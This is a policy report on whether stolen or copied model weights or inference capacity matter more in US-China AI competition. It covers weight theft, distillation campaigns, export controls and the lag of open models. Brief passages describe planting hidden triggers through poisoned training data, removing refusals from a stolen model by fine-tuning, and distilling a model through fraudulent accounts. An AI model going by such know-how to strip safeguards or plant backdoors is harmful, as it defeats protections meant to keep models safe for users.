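# Model Weights or Inference Capacity: Which Is the Main Strategic Asset in AI Competition Between States

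## Model weights, the computers that run them, and how the question arose

A state that wants to use advanced artificial intelligence needs a trained model and computers to run it on. The model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and the computers give the state its inference capacity. People who study competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, disagree about whether weights or inference capacity is the main strategic asset. Some say it is the weights, because anyone who copies them gets for almost nothing a model that was very expensive to develop. Others expect good models to spread despite any effort to stop them, and think the lasting advantage depends on how many copies a state can run and for how long. The answer affects what export controls should cover,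 how much to spend on protecting weights, and what a defence or economics ministry should buy.

### What training produces

Most of the debate concerns large language models, programs that take in text and return text, computer code or commands to other software. Before training, such a model is an architecture, a fixed plan of calculations, filled with random numbers. The program reads text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and predicts the next token. Training repeats this over a vast body of text. After each batch, the software compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding useful answers and correct solutions. The weights are the numbers in the model when training ends.

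Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, singled out the weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because all the difficult inputs to training (computation, data and improvements in method) go into producing them. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation), and a reported training cost of $78 million. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million.

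The product of all this is a file. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion of them. The download was 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is a little over half a byte per weight, and small enough to fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive.

### What running a model requires

Someone who has the weights file still needs the architecture and the hardware. The architecture is rarely much of an obstacle. RAND describes it as far less information than the weights, and says that many employees have to know it and that an outsider might work it out from the structure of the file. The same report put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, so using the hardware to produce a single answer costs very little.

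That price assumes a suitable machine, and even the smallest is fairly large because its chips must hold the weights in fast memory. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to process any one token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, but different tokens use different weights, so all of them must be in memory. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of AI hardware, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Twenty H100s would just hold the file, with hardly any room for the text being processed. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made a similar guess in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that one running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips.

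A university or a well-funded criminal gang could obtain a few dozen chips, but according to Sastry and colleagues, serving a model in high demand to a whole population takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres. They also argue that most AI computation already goes to inference. Amazon's cloud division put the share at 90 percent of its workload, Nvidia at 80 to 90 percent, and Google at 60 percent of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Those figures predate the boom in language models and include uses such as search and translation, so they are a poor guide to how a frontier laboratory divides its chips today. They do show that running models at scale took a large share of computing resources even before the boom.

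Inference capacity depends on more than calculations per second. In a ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim observed that high-bandwidth memory matters more for running models than for training them. A state with a great deal of processing power can still serve few users if it lacks memory, electricity or engineers who can keep a cluster busy.

### How the two assets differ

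Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Chips are rivalrous because a chip working on one job cannot give the same throughput to another. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with trained models, which any number of people can use at once from any number of perfect copies. This makes weights very easy to back up, but it also makes it very hard to regain sole control of them after a theft. A thief leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and once a copy is on the open internet no one can recall it. By RAND's count, this had happened to at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their day by early 2024. The report cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Hackers can also break into a data centre and run their own jobs, but an owner who discovers them can throw them out and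 recover the full capacity.

Weights also go out of date. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, matched GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A spy who had taken GPT-4's weights on the day of its release in March 2023 would have kept the advantage for less than two years. Chips age as well, since newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but the better methods that make old weights obsolete also make existing chips more productive. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim gives the example of a task that once took 500 GPU-hours and now takes 100, so the same hardware could do five times as much of it. A rival's chips become more productive too, so the ratio between the two stocks does not change.

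Inference capacity is slow to build because it is physical. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues reported that companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large chip orders, and that a big data centre can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a power allocation before it can open. Inference capacity is also hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It also depends on a few suppliers. IAPS estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of leading-edge logic chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government can therefore be denied the hardware it needs to expand. If it rents computing abroad, it is also exposed to sabotage, price rises and political pressure on the host country.

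### Why neither is worth anything alone

A crude formula shows how weights and hardware combine. Let *v* be the value of one completed task, *c* the computation the model needs for it, and *C* the computation the state can supply in a day. The daily value is then *v* × *C* / *c*. Better weights raise *v* or lower *c*, and more hardware raises *C*. Doubling *v* has the same effect as doubling *C*, and if the state has no model or no machines, the daily value is zero. Both assets are therefore necessary, but analysts can still disagree about which is scarcer at a given moment and which is harder to replace.

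Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, is a good example of a company with strong model weights but too little inference capacity. It launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, before the weights were public, and Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) described the model's abilities as near those of the top American systems. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reported that the company stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot attributed the pause to requests in the first 48 hours that had brought its cluster close to its maximum, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026).

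A start-up that runs out of chips within two days has misjudged demand, perhaps because it set its prices low, and its shortage does not show that China as a whole is short of chips. Semafor took the episode as a sign of limits on Chinese firms generally, which is plausible but needs national figures to support it. Moonshot also had a way around its shortage because model weights can be copied. It published them, which let other companies run the model on their own machines, as Scientific American noted in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

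The opposite problem, having plenty of chips but no worthwhile model to run on them, is now unlikely because any state with a data centre can download a free model such as Kimi K3. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access through a service. The scarce asset on the model side is therefore the best closed model's lead over the best free one, and the value of stealing weights depends on how large that lead is and how long it lasts.

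### Three tests

Three tests, original to this report, make it easier to compare the assets from case to case.

A second copy of the same weights protects a state against losing the first but adds no ability. To gain more from weights, the state has to get a better model. Another thousand chips add their full throughput if the state has the power to run them and enough useful work for them to do. Such work may not always be available. In the ChinaTalk interview, the historian Chris Miller mentioned reports that renting GPUs cost less in China than in the United States, which is odd for a country supposedly short of them and may have meant that demand was weak. The rush for Kimi K3, however, suggests that demand is strong.

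How long a loss takes to repair depends on what was lost. If an attacker deletes the weights, the owner can restore them from a backup, probably within hours. If an attacker copies them, the owner still has a working model but permanently loses exclusive possession, and can regain a lead only by training a better one. If an attacker destroys a data centre, the owner must rent capacity elsewhere or rebuild, and rebuilding has to wait for chips, electrical transformers and construction crews.

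Model weights are easy for a rival to take, compared with other assets of similar value, and very hard to deny to anyone who already has the file. People who reach a model only through its developer's service are much more vulnerable, because the developer or its government can cut them off in an afternoon. Chips are easier to deny because no one can send a data centre over a network, although a determined buyer can get hardware by deception. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim recounts how TSMC made about three million chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy firm. He estimates that their combined computing power equals that of roughly a million H100s, far more than the smuggling of finished chips ever brought in. This weakens any claim that capacity is safe from theft merely because the hardware is heavy.

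### Tasks that need one success and tasks that need volume

How a state scores on these tests depends a good deal on what it wants the model for. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes a thief who means to run a stolen model at scale from one who wants high performance on a small number of tasks, such as getting the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. The second thief needs the computers only until it has one good answer.

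If attempts at such a single-success task are independent and a correct result can be recognised, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 30 percent, ten attempts give about a 97 percent chance of success. Ten attempts give less than a 10 percent chance when *p* is 1 percent, and reaching 97 percent takes about 350. More capacity can therefore make up for a weaker model, but in this example it takes about 35 times as many attempts. Extra capacity can't help if *p* is zero, and it is wasted once one attempt has succeeded or success is nearly certain.

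OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a model specially trained for programming scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when allowed 50 submissions per problem. When allowed 10,000, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The judges' tests checked each answer. Many tasks of interest to a state have no comparable way to check answers, and for those, 10,000 candidate answers may be little more useful than one.

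By contrast, volume tasks such as translating intercepted messages, maintaining government software, handling tax queries and screening possible drugs yield more as the state does more of them, until it runs out of cases worth the expense. For these tasks, *C* in the formula above counts in full. A stolen model running on a few dozen chips would hardly affect national statistics, but it could be enough for somebody who needs a single dangerous answer. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether weights or capacity matters more, if one is thinking of weapons and the other of the economy.

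### How the debate developed

When RAND published its 2024 report, which grades protection on a scale of five security levels, most analysts still linked power in AI to the size of training runs. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model whose results improved with the computation it spent on each problem. Within a week, a newsletter from Georgetown University's CSET (2024) predicted heavy, continuous spending on inference. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models became hard to ignore. That February, Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in computation per task would lower the importance of securing weights; by the October version he had softened this to "somewhat lower". In April 2025 Heim predicted that China would match American models within the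 year and argued that total computing capacity would matter more. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order restricted the use of models through their developer's service and involved neither stolen weights nor chip shipments. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

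## What a state gains by obtaining another state's model weights

The US order of June 2026 could shut foreigners out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they reached the models through Anthropic's service. A foreign government with its own copy of the weights could have kept running the models. A state that steals weights gains this independence, but those who regard weights as the main asset think the other gains are worth much more.

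### The case for weights at its strongest

A state that steals model weights avoids paying for all the inputs that led RAND to single them out, including training data, which was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the saving is at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more, because published training costs leave out talent and infrastructure. For a country under export controls, the saving in chips may matter more than the money. Heim told ChinaTalk that training a system may take tens of thousands of GPUs, and that stealing the trained weights avoids that requirement.

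The share of a model's total cost that a state saves by stealing the weights depends on how heavily it uses the model. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for about 16 trillion tokens. Three hundred intelligence analysts each using 50,000 tokens a day would take nearly 3,000 years to use that many, while ten million people using the model at the same rate would take about a month. Theft therefore saves a small group of users almost the entire cost, but a national service would save only about as much as it spends on running the model for a month.

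Nevo also argues that almost nothing would stop a thief from abusing the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor their services for misuse. Someone who runs a private copy escapes the monitoring and can remove the refusals through fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the case in his essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be decisive in military competition, and he thinks the companies trying to build it are far from ready to resist a determined foreign intelligence service. He concedes that the theft of GPT-4 would hardly matter. His argument is about the weights of a future system, so anyone who doubts his forecast has little reason to accept his conclusion.

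People who work on AI security also take the danger seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets came first in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights came eighth. The ranking is only partly independent support for Nevo's view, because he is one of the paper's senior authors and others work for a company that sells AI security services, as the paper discloses. Its top item also covers sabotage, which threatens data centres at least as much as weights.

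### Selling access to the model

The case so far is that a thief would gain a lot, but it leaves out what the thief would do with the weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee considers whether each possible use is worth the trouble and is sceptical about several.

One use of stolen weights is to charge the public for access, as the developer does. This needs more inference capacity than most other uses, because a service with many customers takes thousands of chips. Banerjee thinks it would lose money, and gives the example of Russia, which lacks the GPUs and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief who took a model that was better value than anything on the market might briefly be able to sell access, but the developer could then release the same model at a lower price.

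That argument assumes an open market, but China's is closed. Andrew Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony by a CSET researcher to a US congressional commission, notes that American companies block their services in China and that China's internet controls also keep them out. A Chinese company selling a stolen American model at home would therefore not compete with the original. It would still compete with free models such as Kimi K3, and it would use chips that Chinese developers want for their own products.

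A state that offered a service built on stolen weights would risk exposure. A developer can train a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase. According to Banerjee, the owner could then type the phrase into a suspected service to check whether it runs the stolen model.

A government could avoid most of this by running the model only for its own ministries. Stealing the weights might well be worthwhile for that purpose if the model was clearly better than the best free one, but the benefit would grow only in proportion to the chips available to run it.

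### Learning how the developer made it

Banerjee thinks a thief who hoped to learn from the weights how to build the next model would find the architecture "but not much else". The weights are stored as tables of numbers, and from the count and dimensions of the tables an engineer can work out how many layers of calculation the model has and how large each one is. The file does not record which texts the developer used, how it rewarded good answers in the later stages of training, or which experiments failed. Many different courses of training could have produced a model of the same quality, so the thief can't simply work out from the weights how the model was trained.

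Banerjee allows for some exceptions. If the developer trained the model on internal company documents, or if the model kept learning while staff used it, some trade secrets may have ended up in the weights, and the thief could try to extract them by prompting the model. A commenter on the post doubted that today's models contain such secrets. Techniques also exist for inferring something about the training data from a finished model, though Banerjee mentions them only as something a thief could try.

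An intruder may not need any of these techniques. Banerjee says that someone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too. The methods are in code, documents and messages that researchers use every day, whereas few people need to handle the weights file. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks most such secrets would cost too much to protect. He explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a person can carry one in their head and pass it on in a sentence or two. Heim likewise told ChinaTalk that anyone who went to the right parties in San Francisco could pick up ideas that greatly improved the efficiency of training.

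Methods that reduce the computation needed to train a model are sometimes called compute multipliers. A method that halves this computation is as useful to a developer as twice the chips. The developer can also reuse it for the next model, so it stays useful longer than any one set of weights. In a long competition, a state could easily gain more by stealing the methods than by stealing the weights.

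Obtaining another developer's methods does not make up for a shortage of hardware. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If those two companies obtained every method Anthropic had, Anthropic would lose its advantage in method but would still have more than ten times their combined computing budget.

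It is also unclear how much of the knowledge can be stolen in written form. In the ChinaTalk interview, Miller asked whether improvements in AI are like recipes or depend on experience that is hard to write down. Heim said that a rival can't build ASML's lithography machines from stolen blueprints alone because so much of the skill comes from practice, but he suspected that such experience matters less in AI because the field is so young. Lohn adds that companies are now recording their engineers' experience digitally for AI systems to use, so hackers can steal more of it than before.

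### Misuse, and finding out what a rival has

Banerjee's examples of misuse are mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. Surveillance of a whole population requires running a model on huge amounts of data, so a state with few chips could not do much of it, however good its stolen model was. Using a model to help develop a weapon may need only a few dozen chips.

Whether stealing a model is worthwhile for a single-success task depends on what the thief could do with a free one. In the earlier example, the weaker model could match the stronger one by making about 35 times as many attempts. A government that can check the results and run the extra attempts gains little by stealing the better model. If the free model has no chance of succeeding, the government needs the stolen one. The weights most worth stealing for misuse are therefore those of a model that has just gained a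 dangerous ability that no free model has.

A state may also want to know what its rival's best model can do, a motive Banerjee does not list. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that China's reasons for stealing AI had until recently been limited, but that this was changing because leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, particularly in cybersecurity. Outsiders could not try Anthropic's new model, Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn its abilities. Testing the stolen model would take only enough hardware to run a single copy, and the information could be valuable even if the state never used the model for anything else. The motive disappears once the developer offers the model to the public, because anyone can then test it for the price of a subscription.

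### Resale and publication

Selling the weights to other governments takes hardly any inference capacity, since the buyer supplies the chips. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more, about what GPT-4 cost to train, but doubts the weights are worth that much. If free models are only a couple of months behind, the buyer is paying for a short lead. The buyer could not make money by selling access and would learn little about how to build a successor. Banerjee also assumes that only countries competing at the frontier would want to buy.

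Weights are also hard to sell profitably because they are so easy to copy. After the first sale, the buyer can sell them too, and the price will tend to fall with each further sale. Buyers must also worry about hidden triggers. Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant one in a model. He thinks Chinese officials are wary of foreign AI partly for this reason. A government that bought a stolen American model would have to trust both the original developer and the thief, since either could have planted a trigger.

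A thief could also publish the weights for free. Banerjee thinks activists might do this on principle but considers it unlikely for a state, which would face diplomatic consequences if others learned that it had stolen a frontier model from the United States. He may be underestimating the chance that a state would publish. Publishing requires no chips and would immediately end the victim's exclusive control of the model. Lohn observes that free Chinese models already undercut American AI services and reduce American influence as a supplier. Publishing a stolen model would do the same more abruptly. A state with few chips might prefer this to keeping a model it could hardly use, particularly if it thought it could deny responsibility.

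### Training the thief's own models

A state with little hardware could use distillation, which means training a second model on the stolen model's outputs. The second model can acquire similar abilities while being much smaller and cheaper to run. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could use distillation to get around American chip controls and offer comparable abilities at much lower prices.

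The teacher model would only need to run for a short time. Generating ten billion tokens of training text would cost $50,000 at RAND's 2024 price, or $5 million with a larger model that cost a hundred times as much to run. The state would then need chips to train the student model, but the student would let it serve more people with the hardware it had. In the formula *v* × *C* / *c*, distillation lowers *c*, the computation for each task.

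A rival can often copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting answers from the developer's public service. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that such copying bypasses the defences that protect weights. With the weights, though, a thief can generate as many answers as its chips allow, and nobody can cut it off or deliberately spoil the answers. Brundage also expects some cases to require the actual weights, for example when a developer's choice of base model matters a lot. The advantage over ordinary access is largest when the developer has not released the model, because the public can't query it.

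### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

After a state steals a model, the developer keeps improving its own models, and the state gets none of those improvements without breaking in again.

Suppose the best model a state can obtain honestly is always six months behind its rival's best. On 1 January the state steals the rival's newest model. It needs two months to assemble the hardware, adapt the software to its own chips and test for traps, so it can first use the model on 1 March, when the model is already two months behind the rival's latest. The state then benefits from the theft for four months, until 1 July, when the stolen model is six months behind and the state could have had an equally good one without stealing it.

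The benefit also shrinks during those four months. The stolen model is four months better than the alternative in March, two months better in May, and no better in July. If each month of improvement is worth the same amount, immediate use would have brought 6 × 6 / 2 = 18 units of benefit, while use from March brings 4 × 4 / 2 = 8. For a lead of *L* months and a delay of *d* months, the share of the benefit that remains is (1 − *d*/*L*)², which here is 44 percent. A delay lasting a third of the lead therefore removes more than half of the benefit, and a three-month delay would remove three quarters.

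These units measure only how much better the model is, so we have to multiply them by the amount of work the state can run. A state with a tenth of its rival's inference capacity gains about a tenth of what the rival would from the same improvement. The state must also pay for the theft. Brundage cites reports that Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, cost around a billion dollars. At that price, stolen weights would cost $250 million for each month of use. Stealing weights might cost far less than Stuxnet, but a state that had to spend close to a billion dollars would probably do better to wait six months.

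Repeated theft would narrow the gap but not close it. If the state stole the newest model every three months, with the same two-month delay, it would always be between two and five months behind instead of six. Intruders sometimes stay inside a network long enough to do this. Nevo describes how Russian hackers used an update from the software company SolarWinds to enter government agencies and large companies, where they had about 14 months of undetected access. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a similar Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which theft and smuggled chips would keep China's lag to one or two years instead of four or five while the country built up its own chip industry.

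Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one worthless. Nevo replied that it depends on what the thief wants. Obsolescence matters in a long competition over which country has the best models for its economy, although he thought a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more worried about somebody using a stolen model to do something terrible, which would be no less dangerous if the developer had a better model a few months later.

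The "years of advantage" now look doubtful. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, and many of them are free to download, so even a state with no AI industry can use models roughly as good as China's without stealing any. Nevo's point about misuse holds up much better, because an attack can do permanent damage within hours. Theft adds little to this threat once free models have the same dangerous ability, but until then it deprives defenders of time they would otherwise have had to prepare.

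### Would theft be decisive?

Brundage wants strong protection for the most capable weights. Writing in early 2025, he acknowledged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in general-purpose models, and he considered the objections that rivals can distil a model without its weights and that DeepSeek had apparently matched OpenAI's o1 for a few million dollars. He answered that DeepSeek's total costs were much higher, that its R1 model still trailed OpenAI's best, and that some future models would cost billions of dollars to train and be worth protecting whatever happened to the others.

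Brundage's strongest reason for doubt comes from a January 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, in which he imagined that both countries had the best possible reasoning model. Each would still want to use it for cyber operations, homework and cancer research all at once, and to make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each hard problem. The side with more chips could do more of this, so in his view export controls would remain critically important. Brundage was talking about distillation, but the reasoning applies equally to theft, which gives a state at most the model its rival already has and leaves the gap in hardware unchanged. He still concludes that it matters who has the most capable weights.

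The exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research itself. The thief keeps the model private and uses it to improve its own models, so the benefit can last after the stolen model is out of date. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a model in internal use that makes its research five times as fast. In four months OpenAI would make 20 months' progress at the old pace, while a rival without the model would make four months' progress, so the gap would widen by 16 months. If the rival stole the model and gained the same speed, the gap would not widen. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about rapid progress in AI, China steals a model of this kind, called Agent-2, during an arms race with the United States.

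Banerjee thinks that such a theft would make it far easier for a lagging country to overtake its rival. The thief seems more likely to keep pace, because OpenAI would still have the model too, and a thief with less computing power might not manage even that. Heim told ChinaTalk that a country with ten times the computing power of its competitor in effect has ten times as many AI agents working on research. A thief with a tenth of OpenAI's chips would have a tenth as many agents, and fewer chips for testing their ideas. The model that made OpenAI's research five times as fast might make the thief's only slightly faster. So AI research, the use of stolen weights that could matter most to the balance between states, is also one of the uses that need the most computing capacity.

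The number of chances a state expects to have might also affect when it steals model weights. Banerjee suggests that a thief could have only one chance, because developers would tighten their security after the first theft, although he would not be surprised if there were many chances. A state that expected only one would have good reason to wait for a model that can speed up its research instead of stealing one of today's.

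## How rivals get similar models without theft

A state's model weights give it an advantage only while its rivals have nothing as good. Rivals can do their own research, but they can also download models that other developers publish, or train on the answers of models they cannot download. The faster these shortcuts work, the sooner any set of weights loses its strategic value.

### How far free models trail the best

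In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The time since that date was the lag for the day.

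Index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This test is generous, and when they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November (about 153.5). On the stricter test, K2.6 was five months behind when it appeared, and the lag grew daily until someone published a better open model.

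The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure probably makes open models look closer than they are. Edwards and Emberson add that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. A comparison in *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models were about seven months behind.

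On this evidence, the lag seems to be four to eight months. It does not appear to be shrinking, since Epoch AI earlier estimated an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out after Epoch's measurements ended and seems to have narrowed the gap, at least for a while. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and recorded 51 points in mid-June for Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2, against 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5. K3 scored 57.1 on the same version of the index and ranked fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot's own technical report put it a little behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are mostly from public benchmarks, so the doubts about Epoch's figure apply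 to them too.

When Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, it also released the technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently across many chips, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Rivals therefore got some of Moonshot's methods and operating skill as well as the weights, which is more than they would have got by stealing the weights alone.

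They still needed enough suitable chips to hold the file in memory. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate directly in K3's compressed number format, while H100s must convert the weights as they run. It says most teams can only use the model by paying for access to somebody else's copy. Thunder Compute has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites Reuters making the same point. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, about half what some American competitors charge. Most users of this free model will therefore depend on a company with a data centre, much as they would with a closed model.

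### Whether developers will keep publishing

Free models will stay close to the frontier only if capable developers keep publishing them. Some Chinese companies already withhold some models. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) as available only through a service. Epoch roughly estimates that Qwen3-Max took three times as much training compute as the large Qwen3 model Alibaba had published two months earlier.

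So far this has done the rest of the world little harm. Qwen3-Max scored slightly below that earlier open model, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored below Kimi K2.6. It would matter much more if Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek stopped publishing their weights, because the best open models are now theirs. Free models would then fall further behind, but China would not, since its companies would still have the weights. A small state that relies on downloaded models is more exposed to such a change than either leading power.

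### The American debate over Chinese open models

The success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese models. That July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable (both in Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). A White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

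Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of New York Times reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, had pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and help with cyber defence. The administration decided against restrictions for now and focused on making American models more competitive. A former Commerce Department official thought the dispute was mostly about money.

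A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies argued that restrictions would hurt American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading, as The Week's *AI* reported. The companies have an interest in cheap models, but they are right about the spread, because a ban could not take the weights back from anyone who had already downloaded them. A ban could still protect American developers' sales and keep untrusted software out of sensitive networks.

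### How distillation works

A rival can't download a closed model's weights, so it collects the model's answers and trains its own model on them. This process, called distillation, starts with a student model that can already read and write. The developer picks the skills it wants to improve, such as programming, and prepares many prompts that exercise them. It sends these to the closed model, called the teacher, and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out to show the student how to reach them. The developer then throws out bad examples, such as code that fails its tests, and trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, the same way it was originally trained.

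The teacher model can also generate new problems and grade the student model's answers. The student learns from these grades, so it can develop solutions that the teacher never produced. In either case, the developer tests the student, finds where it is still weak and collects more training data.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a rival distilling a model without permission. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) wrote that the companies had "violated corporate law", but in its post Anthropic alleged only breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

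Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but outsiders cannot check most of this.

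### The government response

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable (The Next Web, *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*). The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the originals' full abilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*), but he worried that they could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost (ASIS International).

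A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). A milder bill from October would have a federal standards agency work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary ways to prevent them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

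China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Even a determined crackdown would miss some distillation, because Chinese developers also buy logs of conversations that other people have had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

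### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much abilities extracted from American models have improved Chinese ones. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on this extraction, but the 16 million exchanges show only that the Chinese companies thought the answers worth collecting, not how much worse their models would have been without them.

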